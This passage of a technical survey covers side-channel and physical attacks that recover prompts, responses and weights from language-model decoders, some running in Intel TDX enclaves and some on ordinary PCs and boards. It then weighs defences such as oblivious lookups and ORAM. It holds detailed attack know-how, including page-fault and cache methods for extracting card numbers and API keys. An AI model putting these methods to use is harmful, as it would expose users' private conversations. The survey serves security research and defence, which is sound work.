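AMD and Intel both answered TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are out of scope.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list several people who might get a few minutes with a server. A technician or contractor may already have access to the racks. Someone in the supply chain could install an interposer or swap in a modified memory module before the server reaches the data centre. A government could also compel the provider to grant access.

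The best argument for the vendors is that large data centres are hard to enter. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes Google's facilities as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. It puts the time needed for the TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes once someone is inside. Guards defend well against strangers, but they work for the company the customer wanted the enclave to keep out. A customer who relies on them is therefore trusting the provider, at least to control its staff.

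The argument is even weaker when anyone can supply the server, as in some blockchain networks. Chuang and colleagues report that several of these networks have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors in known locations. A company could do the same for a decoder on a server, but not for one on a customer's phone.

AMD does sell protection against physical attacks in other products. In November 2026, it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI chips for specialised equipment (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). This suggests that AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP protects against partly because of cost and customers.

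### Hearing a word in z = Wh

Encrypting memory doesn't protect information that leaks from the processor itself. A processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. As its circuits switch, they draw slightly different amounts of current for different numbers. The current produces an electromagnetic field that a probe can pick up.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) used this to recover words from Llama 3.2 1B. They ran a compressed version of the model in llama.cpp on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer with an Arm CPU. They held a loop-shaped probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor, and connected it to an oscilloscope.

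A recording of one token shows the embedding lookup, the 16 transformer layers and then the final multiplication, z = Wh. This multiplication revealed the words and took about 22.5 milliseconds. The most useful signal came from the middle of that period, when the processor was multiplying the rows of W by the hidden state h.

This multiplication is a good target because the processor uses the same h with all 128,256 rows, so an attacker with a probe has many chances to measure the same 2,048 secret numbers.

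To train their attack, Alhalawani and colleagues chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of the words, and repeated this until they had 2,415 recordings for each word, or 120,750 in total. They turned each recording into a picture of how its frequencies changed over time, and trained an image-recognition network on 84,524 of them. On recordings it hadn't seen, the network picked the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

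The attacker might not need so many recordings. Accuracy was 66.1% with 100 recordings per word and 89.0% with 250. However, this network always picks one of its 50 words, even if the model outputs something else. When Alhalawani and colleagues tested it on other medical words, it often gave a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker might still correctly conclude that the user was discussing their health.

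Their second attack can in principle recover any word. A network estimates the hidden state from the recording, and the attacker multiplies the estimate by W, which is public for this model, to score every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. That version did badly on new words, so the researchers adjusted the training to improve results on them.

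For 25 words left out of the training, the adjusted network ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five. The median rank was 54 out of 128,256. The attack can therefore narrow a new word down to a small part of the vocabulary but can't yet identify it. An earlier version, given the word "clinic", returned related words such as "doctor" and "patient". An attacker could probably do better by combining the candidates for several neighbouring words and keeping the combinations that make sense, but Alhalawani and colleagues didn't test this.

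They also tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state, and recovered the key word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one word, so the result mostly confirms that the hidden state contains the word the model is about to say. Recovering a paragraph about someone's symptoms would be a much harder test.

### From the laboratory to a real device

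The researchers made the attack easier by fixing the processor's clock at 1,500 megahertz, whereas a normal device changes its speed constantly. They also added a signal to the software to mark the beginning and end of the multiplication, and used it to trim each recording. A real attacker would have to find the multiplication in a longer recording. Alhalawani and colleagues think pattern matching could do this and better equipment could handle a changing clock, but they offer no measurements.

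The attacker also has to train the network on recordings from a reference device and then use it on the victim's. The training and test recordings in the experiment came from the same collection, so the 97.2% doesn't measure how well the attack works on another device or another day. Small differences in the probe's position or between two boards could reduce that figure considerably.

The model ran on the CPU, whereas many devices would use a GPU or an NPU. These chips do many calculations at once, which may blur the signal. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) still extracted neural-network weights from a GPU using a probe placed close to it. They also detected leakage from a language model on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 from further away, but this was a proof of concept and far from enough to copy the model.

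Attackers usually extract weights by testing guesses. An attacker who knows the inputs to a calculation guesses a weight, predicts how the emission should change from one input to the next, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so guessing one is easy, but Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker often doesn't need them all. Someone who wants to copy a company's improved version of a public model, for example, might need only the parts the company changed.

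### Whether an enclave would change the signal

Alhalawani and colleagues didn't run the model in an enclave, so their results don't show whether one would reduce the emission. But there are good reasons to expect that an ordinary enclave would make little difference. Isolation controls which software can reach the data, and memory encryption protects the data outside the chip, but neither changes the multiplication. If llama.cpp ran in TrustZone on the same Raspberry Pi, the same CPU cores would multiply the same numbers, and the probe would pick up much the same field.

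An enclave could still make the second attack harder by hiding the weights, because that attack needs W to turn an estimated hidden state into a word. Extracting the weights would be harder too, because the inputs to a language model's first layer come from the embedding table, which would also be secret. But the 50-word attack needs neither W nor the embedding table. An attacker could buy the same phone, ask it to say each word a few hundred times and record the results.

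A compromised operating system might even help the attacker with the timing. In TZ-LLM, Linux manages the NPU's power and can detect when each protected job starts and finishes. An attacker who controlled Linux could perhaps hold the clock steady and mark the start of each job, which would give a real attack two of the main advantages the experiment had. Combining a software attack with a physical probe could therefore be more dangerous than using either alone.

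To reduce the signal, designers would have to change the calculation or the device. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest metal shielding, a random order of calculation, and masking, a technique from cryptography. Masking the final multiplication would work roughly as follows. The decoder picks a random list of numbers u and calculates Wu and W(h − u) separately. It then adds the results:

Wu + W(h − u) = Wh.

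If the decoder splits h into u and h − u using suitable arithmetic, neither part reveals anything about h on its own. Multiplying both parts takes about 526 million multiplications per token instead of 263 million. The scores become visible again when the decoder adds the two results, so it would also need to protect the choice of token. An attacker might try to combine measurements from both halves, as researchers do when they attack masked cryptography.

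Changing the order of the rows would add less overhead but might not be enough. Each row would still be multiplied by the same hidden state, in the same order, so the decoder would probably have to shuffle the calculations within each row too. Alhalawani and colleagues didn't build or measure any of these defences.

### Phones and PCs

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones needn't worry about DDRop, which targets servers. The attack exploits TDX's page tables, and phones don't have TDX. Phone memory is also harder to reach. Server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, so an attacker can fit an interposer between the module and the slot. Phone makers usually stack the memory on top of the processor or solder it to the board, so an attacker would have to remove tiny chips and reconnect them without damaging the hardware.

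This is a practical obstacle, and it may hide a weaker design. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory by itself. If a phone running TZ-LLM had no other memory encryption, anyone who managed to watch its memory connection could read the decrypted weights as the processor fetched them, without a dictionary or stale page tables. A thief would probably find this too difficult to be worthwhile, but a rival company that wanted a valuable model might not, especially since it could practise on as many phones as it liked.

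Desktop PCs are easier to attack than phones because most of them have memory slots. Some PCs encrypt their memory, but *YAVIN (2026)*, a design for secure computing inside memory chips, explains that Intel's Total Memory Encryption and AMD's Secure Memory Encryption both use AES-XTS, the same deterministic method that TEE.fail exploited. A decoder in a Windows enclave on such a PC could therefore leak repeated values to someone monitoring the memory bus. However, the published interposers fit server memory, so an attacker would have to redesign the board for PC modules and show that it works.

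The electromagnetic attack doesn't depend on how the maker packages the memory, and a Raspberry Pi's CPU is more like a phone's than a server's is. But the probe must be in place while the device is producing text. A thief who steals a locked phone can't use the attack to recover earlier conversations, and the phone's owner can already read them. The most exposed devices are probably shared ones that few people watch, such as an AI medical assistant on a clinic's front desk.

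## Recovering a decoder's text from its memory accesses

Software can also recover a decoder's text, without access to the circuit board, by working out which memory addresses the decoder uses. Encryption doesn't hide those addresses, and they depend on the text whenever the decoder looks up a token in the tokenizer, embedding or detokenizer table.

The contents of these tables are often public. Anyone can download Llama 3.2 1B, for example, and see which word each entry belongs to. An attacker who knows where each entry sits in memory can therefore turn a list of addresses back into text.

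### A decoder with five words

Processors copy memory into their caches in blocks of 64 bytes, called lines. Each line can go into only one small group of slots, called a set. The L1 cache of a typical PC has 64 sets, and a line's position within its 4-kilobyte memory page determines its set. Two lines 4,096 bytes apart therefore share a set.

Suppose that a detokenizer's table starts at the beginning of a page and each entry fills one line. Token i then starts at byte 64 × i, and its set is the remainder after dividing i by 64. Five of the tokens are:

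| Word | Token number | Starts at byte | Page | Cache set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 5 | 320 | 0 | 5 |
| test | 12 | 768 | 0 | 12 |
| was | 30 | 1,920 | 0 | 30 |
| positive | 3 | 192 | 0 | 3 |
| umbrella | 67 | 4,288 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the decoder outputs "Your test was positive", and an attacker who can see only which cache sets are accessed observes sets 5, 12, 30 and 3. The first three sets each correspond to one word, but set 3 matches both "positive" and "umbrella". The attacker can guess correctly because "Your test was umbrella" makes no sense. If set 3 had matched "positive" and "negative" instead, the context wouldn't have helped.

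An attacker who sees only pages observes 0, 0, 0 and 0, which reveals almost nothing. But one who sees both pages and sets can identify every word without guessing, because "positive" and "umbrella" are on different pages.

Real tables have many more collisions. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, give a formula for the set that a token uses. With the sizes above, it becomes

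set = ⌊(i × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋

where E is the size of one entry in bytes. With Llama 3.2 1B's vocabulary, about 2,000 tokens share each set. Knowing the set provides 6 of the roughly 17 bits needed to pick out one token.

Attackers can observe memory accesses in several ways:

- **Page faults.** The host makes a page temporarily unavailable. When the enclave tries to use it, the processor stops and tells the host which page the enclave wanted.
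- **Shared memory.** The attacker and the decoder both use the same copy of a file. The attacker removes a line from the cache and later times how long it takes to read. If the read is fast, the decoder has probably used that line in the meantime.
- **Competition for space.** The attacker fills a cache set with data and later checks whether the decoder has pushed any of it out. This works without shared memory, but it reveals only the set.

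### Reading prompts inside Intel TDX

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined page faults with cache measurements to read prompts inside a confidential virtual machine. Their attack, TDXRay, worked on all three generations of Intel server processor they tested and required no changes to the virtual machine. The attacker has to control the host, as a cloud operator does.

The host can't edit a confidential virtual machine's page tables, but TDX lets it temporarily block part of the machine's memory for jobs such as moving the machine to another server. TDXRay blocks the pages that hold the tokenizer's table and records which page the virtual machine tries to use.

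It then checks which lines of that page are in the cache. The host can't read the data, but the processor handles its attempt to do so differently if the virtual machine has recently used the line. On one of the chips, the attempt then takes over 150 clock cycles longer than the usual 350 or so. TDXRay doesn't need single-stepping, so Intel's countermeasure against that technique doesn't stop it.

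The researchers attacked the tokenizer in llama.cpp, which sorts its vocabulary into numbered buckets. Hornetz and colleagues illustrate the leak with the prompt "Hello World":

1. A public formula assigns "Hello" to bucket 2,813.
2. The tokenizer checks the entries in that bucket one by one. It passes "PAINT" and stops at "Hello".
3. The same formula assigns " World" to bucket 3,642. The tokenizer passes " Gener" and "thereum" and stops at " World".

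The entries in a bucket usually lie on different pages, so the attacker can follow each search and see where it ends. If two entries share a cache line, the attacker can often use the formula to work out which one belongs to the bucket.

The tokenizer also looks up many fragments before it produces the final tokens. For "Please reverse", these include "lea", "ver" and "lease". The recovered text is therefore messy, but it contains the whole prompt in readable stretches. Hornetz and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out the prompt.

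They tested the attack on 500 questions from a public dataset and let the victim process each one only once. They measured character similarity as

1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" differ by two changes, so their similarity is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. A fairly high score can therefore hide an important mistake.

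In a further test, they generated 500 fictitious customer profiles and counted how often the raw output contained a secret exactly.

| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| US Social Security number recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
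| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered exactly | 79.2% | 93.6% |

A user would be unlikely to notice the attack, because tokenizing a question while it ran took only 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

These results assume that the attacker has already found the tokenizer's table. Llama's table covers 2,175 pages scattered around the virtual machine's memory. Finding them took the researchers about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts of their own. They calculate that combining several tests in each prompt could cut the number of prompts to about 120. The table stays in place until the program restarts, so a cloud operator could find it once and read everybody's prompts until then. Frequent restarts would force the operator to repeat the search more often.

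The test machine also had a single processor core and ran a simple program written for the experiment. A busy service that tokenizes several prompts at once might be harder to follow.

Hornetz and colleagues expect the detokenizer to leak responses in a similar way. Each entry in llama.cpp's detokenizer table takes 40 bytes, so a 64-byte cache line overlaps only two or three entries. They did not test this, and TDXRay's measured results cover only prompts.

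### Protected GPUs and Intel's reply

Running the model on a GPU with confidential computing doesn't stop TDXRay, because the tokenizer leaks the prompt on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, and companies that adapt a public model usually leave its vocabulary unchanged. A secret vocabulary built from scratch would block the attack in its present form, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such vocabularies rare.

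In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and several companies that use confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Intel replied publicly in April 2026 that the attack "can be mitigated in software inside the TEE" if developers follow its guidance on side channels. It did not announce any change to TDX.

Intel is right that software can fix this leak. Hornetz and colleagues built an oblivious lookup for the tokenizer, whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, so watching them reveals nothing about it. But unmodified llama.cpp doesn't use such a lookup.

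Intel could also make the attack harder by adding a TDX setting that lets a virtual machine forbid the host from blocking its pages. TDX has no such setting, even though many virtual machines never need the features that rely on blocking. Intel's reply leaves the problem to each developer, though a new setting might reduce it for all of them.

### When skipping work reveals the text

Matrix multiplications normally reveal little about the text, but some programs save time by reading only the weights they need, which creates another leak.

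After the attention step in each layer, the model calculates a number for each of several thousand "neurons". It then uses these numbers to combine lists of weights:

output = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here a₁ is the number for neuron 1, d₁ is that neuron's list of weights, and so on. In some models, most of the a values are zero for any given token, so a program can skip the corresponding weights without changing the result. But different tokens activate different neurons, so which weights the program uses depends on the text.

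In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) exploited this in a real TDX virtual machine by attacking PowerInfer, a program that runs language models and skips inactive neurons. In four of the five models they tested, one neuron's weights take 8 kilobytes, or two full pages, and in the fifth they take 6 kilobytes. The attacker can therefore tell from page faults, without cache measurements, whether the program used a neuron.

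Watching every neuron would slow the model down and might reveal the attack, so Jo and colleagues chose up to 100 neurons in the first layer that best distinguish one token from another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs at least 15 neurons, because 15 neurons can produce 32,768 different patterns of active and inactive. More are useful because neurons don't divide the vocabulary so evenly.

The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights and recovers the text one token at a time:

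1. The attacker's copy ranks all possible next tokens by how likely they are, given the text recovered so far.
2. Starting with the most likely token, the attacker calculates which of the watched neurons it would activate.
3. The attacker accepts the first token whose pattern matches the observed one, adds it to the text and moves on.

This method recovers both prompts and responses, because both pass through the same layers. Monitoring 100 neurons was enough to achieve a BLEU score above 0.95 for all five models on all five datasets. BLEU measures how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The monitoring made the model 3.7% to 7.2% slower, compared with 33% to 114% when Jo and colleagues monitored the whole first layer.

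The mistakes can be hard to spot because the attacker tries likely words first. In an example with only 40 neurons, the attack recovered "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". An attacker who wanted a date of birth would need to check whether other years also fitted the pattern.

Many companies customize a public model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they keep private. Jo and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked if the attacker had only the public model. For four of the five models, the recovered text had a BLEU score of at least 0.9845 with 200 neurons. For the fifth, OPT-6.7b, it scored 0.9103 with 400. The adapters in this test were small and changed only the attention steps, so the results may not apply to more heavily retrained models.

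A GPU can help against this attack if it does all the work on the neurons. Moving only half of the neurons to the GPU is less reliable. When Jo and colleagues assumed that the GPU handled the most active half, they still recovered the text perfectly from three models by watching 50 of the remaining neurons. The attack scored 0.904 on Nemotron-3-8B with 400 neurons, but it failed almost completely on OPT-6.7b, where it scored 0.03.

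SparSEEty threatens fewer systems than TDXRay does, because most programs don't skip neurons. Two of the models in the study, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, don't naturally produce many zeros, so the researchers modified the program to discard the smaller half of their values. But developers have good reasons to skip neurons on phones, where memory and battery power are limited. Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar concern because they choose different groups of weights for different tokens.

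TDXRay's attacker must be able to send prompts to the decoder but doesn't need the weights, while SparSEEty's attacker needs the base model's weights but doesn't have to send any prompts. Restricting a service to trusted users would therefore hinder TDXRay but not SparSEEty.

### Spying from another app

Researchers have also used an unprivileged program to recover text from a decoder running on the same ordinary PC, outside any enclave.

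*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a spy program that monitors a decoder's embedding table without sending the decoder any prompts. Local AI programs usually load a model by mapping its file into memory, and the operating system keeps one copy that all programs mapping the file share. The spy program opens the same file and can then use the shared memory to detect which rows of the table the decoder has read.

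The model looks up each new token in the embedding table, so these lookups reveal the response in order. They occur at a regular rate, about 100 per second in one test, whereas false signals appear at random times. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to use this timing to remove false tokens and fill in missing ones. The recovered responses had an average character similarity of 94.8% to the originals.

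Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes all their tokens together, so the order is lost. A second language model has to put the words back in order, using the recovered response as a clue. The recovered prompts had an average similarity to the originals of 82.7%, but this fell to about a third for prompts of around 200 tokens. Even these long prompts kept much the same meaning, judging by their scores of at least 92% on a standard measure of semantic similarity.

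Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, attacked the same table but watched only selected tokens. Watching more tokens covers more of the vocabulary, but each check takes time, and the cache may evict the evidence before the attacker checks again. Watching about 200 tokens worked best in their tests.

The attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text from a single response. It recovered 80% to 90% of an API key, a kind of password for online services, in one pass. The keys in the experiment were easier to recover because they were random strings of digits and a few letters, which use a much smaller part of the vocabulary. To recover the complete key, the key had to appear 66 times when the attack monitored 50 tokens, and 9 times when the attack monitored 400.

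The studies disagree about how many PCs have this problem. Weiss and colleagues argue that the embedding table stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, which would prevent the attack. But Gao and colleagues tested ten popular programs with their default settings and successfully attacked nine of them when the model used a GPU. Only Hugging Face's Transformers did the lookup on the GPU. The direct tests by Gao and colleagues are better evidence, at least for the versions available in early 2025.

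### Recovering responses from the detokenizer

Weiss and colleagues attacked the detokenizer, which runs on the CPU even when the GPU does everything else. Their spy program can't share the detokenizer's table, but it can share the detokenizer's code, because operating systems keep one copy of a common library for all programs. The spy program watches that code to learn when the decoder is about to output a token, then checks all 64 sets of the L1 cache.

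The spy has to run at the same time as the decoder, on the same processor core. Many PC processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading.

A classifier that tried to identify tokens from individual measurements was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups, gave each group a symbol, and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text. The model uses context to choose between tokens, much as a reader would reject "Your test was umbrella".

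The attacker first has to learn which measurements go with which tokens by sending prompts to the decoder. In one setup, this took 250 specially designed prompts and about six minutes. An attacker who wanted to look like a normal user could get a similar result with about 7,650 ordinary questions over three hours. This mapping works only until the decoder restarts.

The table shows the share of complete responses that Weiss and colleagues counted as recovered. Each range covers two programs for running the model, llama.cpp and Transformers. The laptop had an Intel Core i7-8650U and the desktop an i7-11700K.

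| Dataset | Machine | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (general conversation) | Laptop | 85.2–86.1% | 56.7–72.0% |
| UltraChat (general conversation) | Desktop | 84.0–87.4% | 73.3–74.8% |
| ChatDoctor (medical questions) | Laptop | 90.1–92.9% | 59.8–78.6% |
| ChatDoctor (medical questions) | Desktop | 91.3–92.8% | 80.6–81.2% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Laptop | 88.4–95.9% | 49.4–71.4% |
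| Code-Alpaca (programming) | Desktop | 89.7–90.6% | 84.7–86.9% |

Llama 3 is harder to attack than Phi-3-mini, probably because its vocabulary is four times as large. About 2,000 of its tokens share each cache set, compared with about 500 for Phi-3-mini.

These percentages overstate the attack's accuracy. Another language model rated whether each recovered conversation had the same meaning as the original, and its ratings were sometimes too lenient. In one case counted as a success, a sentence about the symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become one about cyanobacteria and fungi. It still mentioned fatigue and sleep problems, but an attacker would have learned the wrong diagnosis.

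The researchers also collected the measurements separately and matched them to existing texts. They then ran a more realistic test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers. Judged on only the first 32 tokens, the attack recovered the meaning of 30.1% of responses, compared with 61.6% in the corresponding prepared test. In the prepared test on a newer Intel laptop chip, it recovered the meaning of 38.4% of responses from Phi-3-mini and 32.0% from Llama 3, again judged on the first 32 tokens. An attacker would therefore miss or garble most responses on a current PC, but could still learn a lot from an agent that runs all day.

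### The attacks compared

The accuracy figures in the next table use different measures, so they don't provide a ranking.

| Study | Inside an enclave? | Privilege needed | Step that leaks | Text recovered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues (TDXRay) | Yes, Intel TDX | Control of the host | Tokenizer lookups | Prompts, with 91.5% and 94.2% character similarity | Attacker knows the vocabulary, can send prompts and has located the table |
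| Jo and colleagues (SparSEEty) | Yes, Intel TDX | Control of the host | Skipped neurons | Prompts and responses, with BLEU above 0.95 | Program skips neurons on the CPU; attacker has the base model's weights |
| Weiss and colleagues (Detokenization Leaks) | No | Ordinary app | Detokenizer lookups | Meaning of 49% to 96% of responses in prepared tests, and of 30% of openings on a live agent | Attacker shares a core and a software library with the decoder, and can send prompts |
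| Gao and colleagues (I Know What You Said) | No | Ordinary app | Embedding lookups | Responses with 94.8% character similarity; prompts with 82.7% | Attacker shares the model's memory; lookups run on the CPU |
| Adiletta and Sunar (Spill The Beans) | No | Ordinary app | Embedding lookups | 80% to 90% of an API key; up to 40% of English text | Attacker shares the model's memory and picks useful tokens to watch |

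### What would carry over to a phone or PC enclave

None of these studies attacked TrustZone, a Windows enclave or an Apple exclave. Whether their methods would work there depends on what the enclave still shares with the rest of the device.

The two attacks on the embedding table would fail in their present form if the enclave kept its own copy of the model. TZ-LLM, for example, decrypts the weights in protected memory, so a spy program can't share that copy. The attacker would have to detect competition for cache space instead, which reveals much less about large table rows. In the 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, a row takes 2,048 bytes, or 32 cache lines, and so fills half of the L1 cache's 64 sets. If the table starts at the beginning of a page, even-numbered tokens use one half and odd-numbered tokens use the other, so the attacker would learn only one bit about each token.

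The detokenizer is a better target because its entries are smaller. An attack from an ordinary app would still be difficult, since the app couldn't share the enclave's code to time its measurements. The app would also need to run on the same core at the same time as the enclave, which requires simultaneous multithreading, and phone processors generally don't offer it.

A compromised operating system could get around both problems. It starts the enclave's work and collects its results, so it may already know when the decoder outputs a token. Because TrustZone's two worlds take turns on the same cores, the operating system could fill the cache, let the enclave produce one token, and check the cache after regaining control. This would work only if the enclave's traces stayed in the cache after the switch, and the enclave could remove them by clearing the L1 cache each time it stopped.

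The attacks in TDXRay and SparSEEty would work against an on-device enclave only if the operating system could block access to individual pages of the enclave's memory and detect when the enclave tried to use them. TZ-LLM doesn't give Linux an obvious way to do this, because the secure world takes control of whole blocks of memory and shuts Linux out. Other designs may leave more of the memory management to the normal operating system, so their developers would need to check whether it could block and monitor pages this way. If the operating system could observe page faults, each fault on the embedding table would narrow the token down to two candidates, because a 4-kilobyte page holds two of Llama's 2,048-byte embedding rows.

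A device enclave might also remove conditions that the server attacks relied on. SparSEEty needs the base model's weights, which TZ-LLM keeps secret. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead send many prompts and record the pattern each token produces, but they didn't test this. The computation that skips neurons would also have to run on the CPU, whereas TZ-LLM sends much of the model's work to the NPU. The tokenizer and detokenizer would probably stay on the CPU, however, and any app that can use the phone's assistant could send the prompts needed to study them.

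The leak would make no practical difference in designs such as TZ-LLM, where Linux already sees the prompt and the answer. Side channels become important when a developer promises to hide the text from the operating system, and keeping that promise requires protecting the table lookups as well.

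## Measured defences that hide the decoder's memory accesses

The simplest form of oblivious lookup hides which table entry a decoder uses by reading every entry each time and keeping only the right one. Someone watching the memory then sees the same addresses in the same order whatever the text is.

The detokenizer can afford it. If each of Llama 3.2 1B's 128,256 entries takes 64 bytes, the decoder reads

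128,256 × 64 = 8,208,384 bytes,

or about 8.2 megabytes, for every token of output. At 50 tokens per second, that comes to about 410 megabytes per second. The 8-bit model already reads about 1.2 gigabytes of weights per token, so the scan adds less than 1% to the data it reads.

Hornetz and colleagues counted 346 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary that are too long for this layout's 64-byte entries. The longest takes 128 bytes, so doubling the size of every entry would fit them all. This would increase the data read for each token to 16.4 megabytes, which is still small.

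### Code that does the same thing every time

Constant-access programming makes the processor do the same work for every entry in the scan. If the code copied only the matching entry's text, the processor would run extra instructions when it reached that entry, and an attacker could look for that point.

Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, calculate a mask m for each entry. It consists entirely of ones for the wanted entry and entirely of zeros for the others. The effect is

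result = (entry AND m) OR (result AND NOT m).

The processor carries out this update for every entry, but only the wanted one changes the result.

The step that chooses the next token needs similar treatment. A decoder that always picks the highest-scoring token can go through all the scores and update the maximum in the same way. Umar and colleagues found that this added less than 0.4% to generation time. A decoder that draws tokens at random would also have to go through the whole list, because stopping at the chosen token would reveal its position.

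Scanning is more expensive for the embedding table, whose rows are much longer. Umar and colleagues measured the cost for GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million weights, inside an SGX enclave. They also tested two alternatives:

- **Circuit ORAM** is a type of oblivious RAM (ORAM), which hides accesses by moving data around. It assigns each row to a random path through a tree. To find a row, the software reads the whole path and then assigns the row to a new one.
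- **Deep hash embedding** replaces the table with a small neural network that calculates each row from the token's number. Every token requires the same calculation, so there is no lookup to observe.

| Method | Time to process a 256-token prompt | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Reading every row | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
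| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

Reading every row of the table made each output token take 53% longer, though the table holds only about 14% of the model's weights. The estimate of less than 1% for the detokenizer counts only the data read, so it may be too low.

Deep hash embedding is the fastest protected method for prompts, but the developer has to retrain the whole model. The change slightly raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.6 to 15.0. Umar and colleagues assumed that a trusted device runs the tokenizer and detokenizer, so their measurements cover only the embedding table and the calculations after it.

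### Why prompts need more lookups

The detokenizer makes one lookup per token, but a tokenizer needs many. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from single characters. For " BPE", with a space in front, it works as follows:

1. The tokenizer looks up the four characters: the space, "B", "P" and "E".
2. It looks up each neighbouring pair in a table of merge rules, which gives every permitted pair a priority.
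3. It joins the pair with the highest priority, the space and "B".
4. It checks the new set of pairs and joins "P" and "E".
5. It finds no rule for joining " B" and "PE", so it stops with those two tokens.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, measured an average of 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1. Its vocabulary and merge rules have 408,147 entries in total, which take about 6.5 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Reading all of them for every lookup in a 500-token prompt would take

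500 × 15.5 × 6.5 MB ≈ 50 GB

of reading before the model could start. A 500-token answer would need only about 4.1 gigabytes for the detokenizer, spread over ten seconds at 50 tokens per second.

### The TDXRay researchers' tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues tried a more efficient method to stop their own attack. They stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in a data-oblivious map, a table that finds an entry by its text without revealing which entry it found. In a test on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the map was 52.5 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table.

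Ordinary lookups are so fast that even the protected ones took only microseconds per token. Hornetz and colleagues therefore concluded that, for short prompts, the model's calculations would still take most of the time.

They ran this test on a desktop Core i9 processor, not in a TDX virtual machine, and measured only the table. Lee and colleagues later built a version of the same design into a working TDX server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It handled about 0.85 requests per second with 4,000-word prompts, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 for an unprotected server. Each lookup rearranges the data, so lookups for different users must run one at a time. This makes the design too slow for a busy server, though it may suit a device with one user.

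Hornetz and colleagues also considered arranging the table with a secret random formula, which has lower overhead. They don't regard this as a complete solution, because other attacks might work even if the attacker doesn't know the whole arrangement.

### Square-root ORAM

Square-root ORAM reads only one entry from the main table for each lookup. Suppose a table has nine entries and the tokenizer looks up "the", "test" and then "the" again.

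1. The software adds three dummy entries and puts all 12 in a secret random order. It also sets up an empty buffer with room for three entries.
2. To find "the", it reads the whole buffer. The word isn't there, so the software fetches it from its place in the table, say slot 7, and puts a copy in the buffer.
3. It does the same for "test", which is in slot 2.
4. It finds the second "the" in the buffer. It still reads a slot it hasn't used before, a dummy in slot 11, because reading nothing would reveal that a word had repeated.
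5. The buffer is now full. The software empties it and puts all 12 entries in a new secret order.

An observer sees slots 7, 2 and 11. Any other three words would also have produced three different, random-looking slots. The reshuffle must follow a fixed sequence of comparisons, or the observer could track each entry to its new slot.

With N entries, the buffer normally holds about √N of them. For Llama 3.1's 408,147 entries, that is 639, so the software would have to reshuffle the table after about 41 tokens. Lee and colleagues measured how much this and other simple defences slow the tokenizer:

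| Defence | Slowdown of the tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Running the tokenizer on the GPU | 631.7× |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1× |
| Circuit ORAM | 19.3× |
| Square-root ORAM, not counting reshuffles | 3.6× |

The GPU performs poorly because each merge depends on the previous one, while GPUs are designed to do many similar calculations at once. Tables stored on the GPU would at least be hidden from the host.

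Protecting a whole program causes much larger slowdowns than these. *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning* (2021) applied ORAM to the memory accesses of a JPEG image decoder. This removed the leak, but processing the accesses for one image took several hours, whereas the decoder normally finishes in 100 milliseconds. Text decoders are easier to protect because they have only a few tables to hide.

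### OTRO

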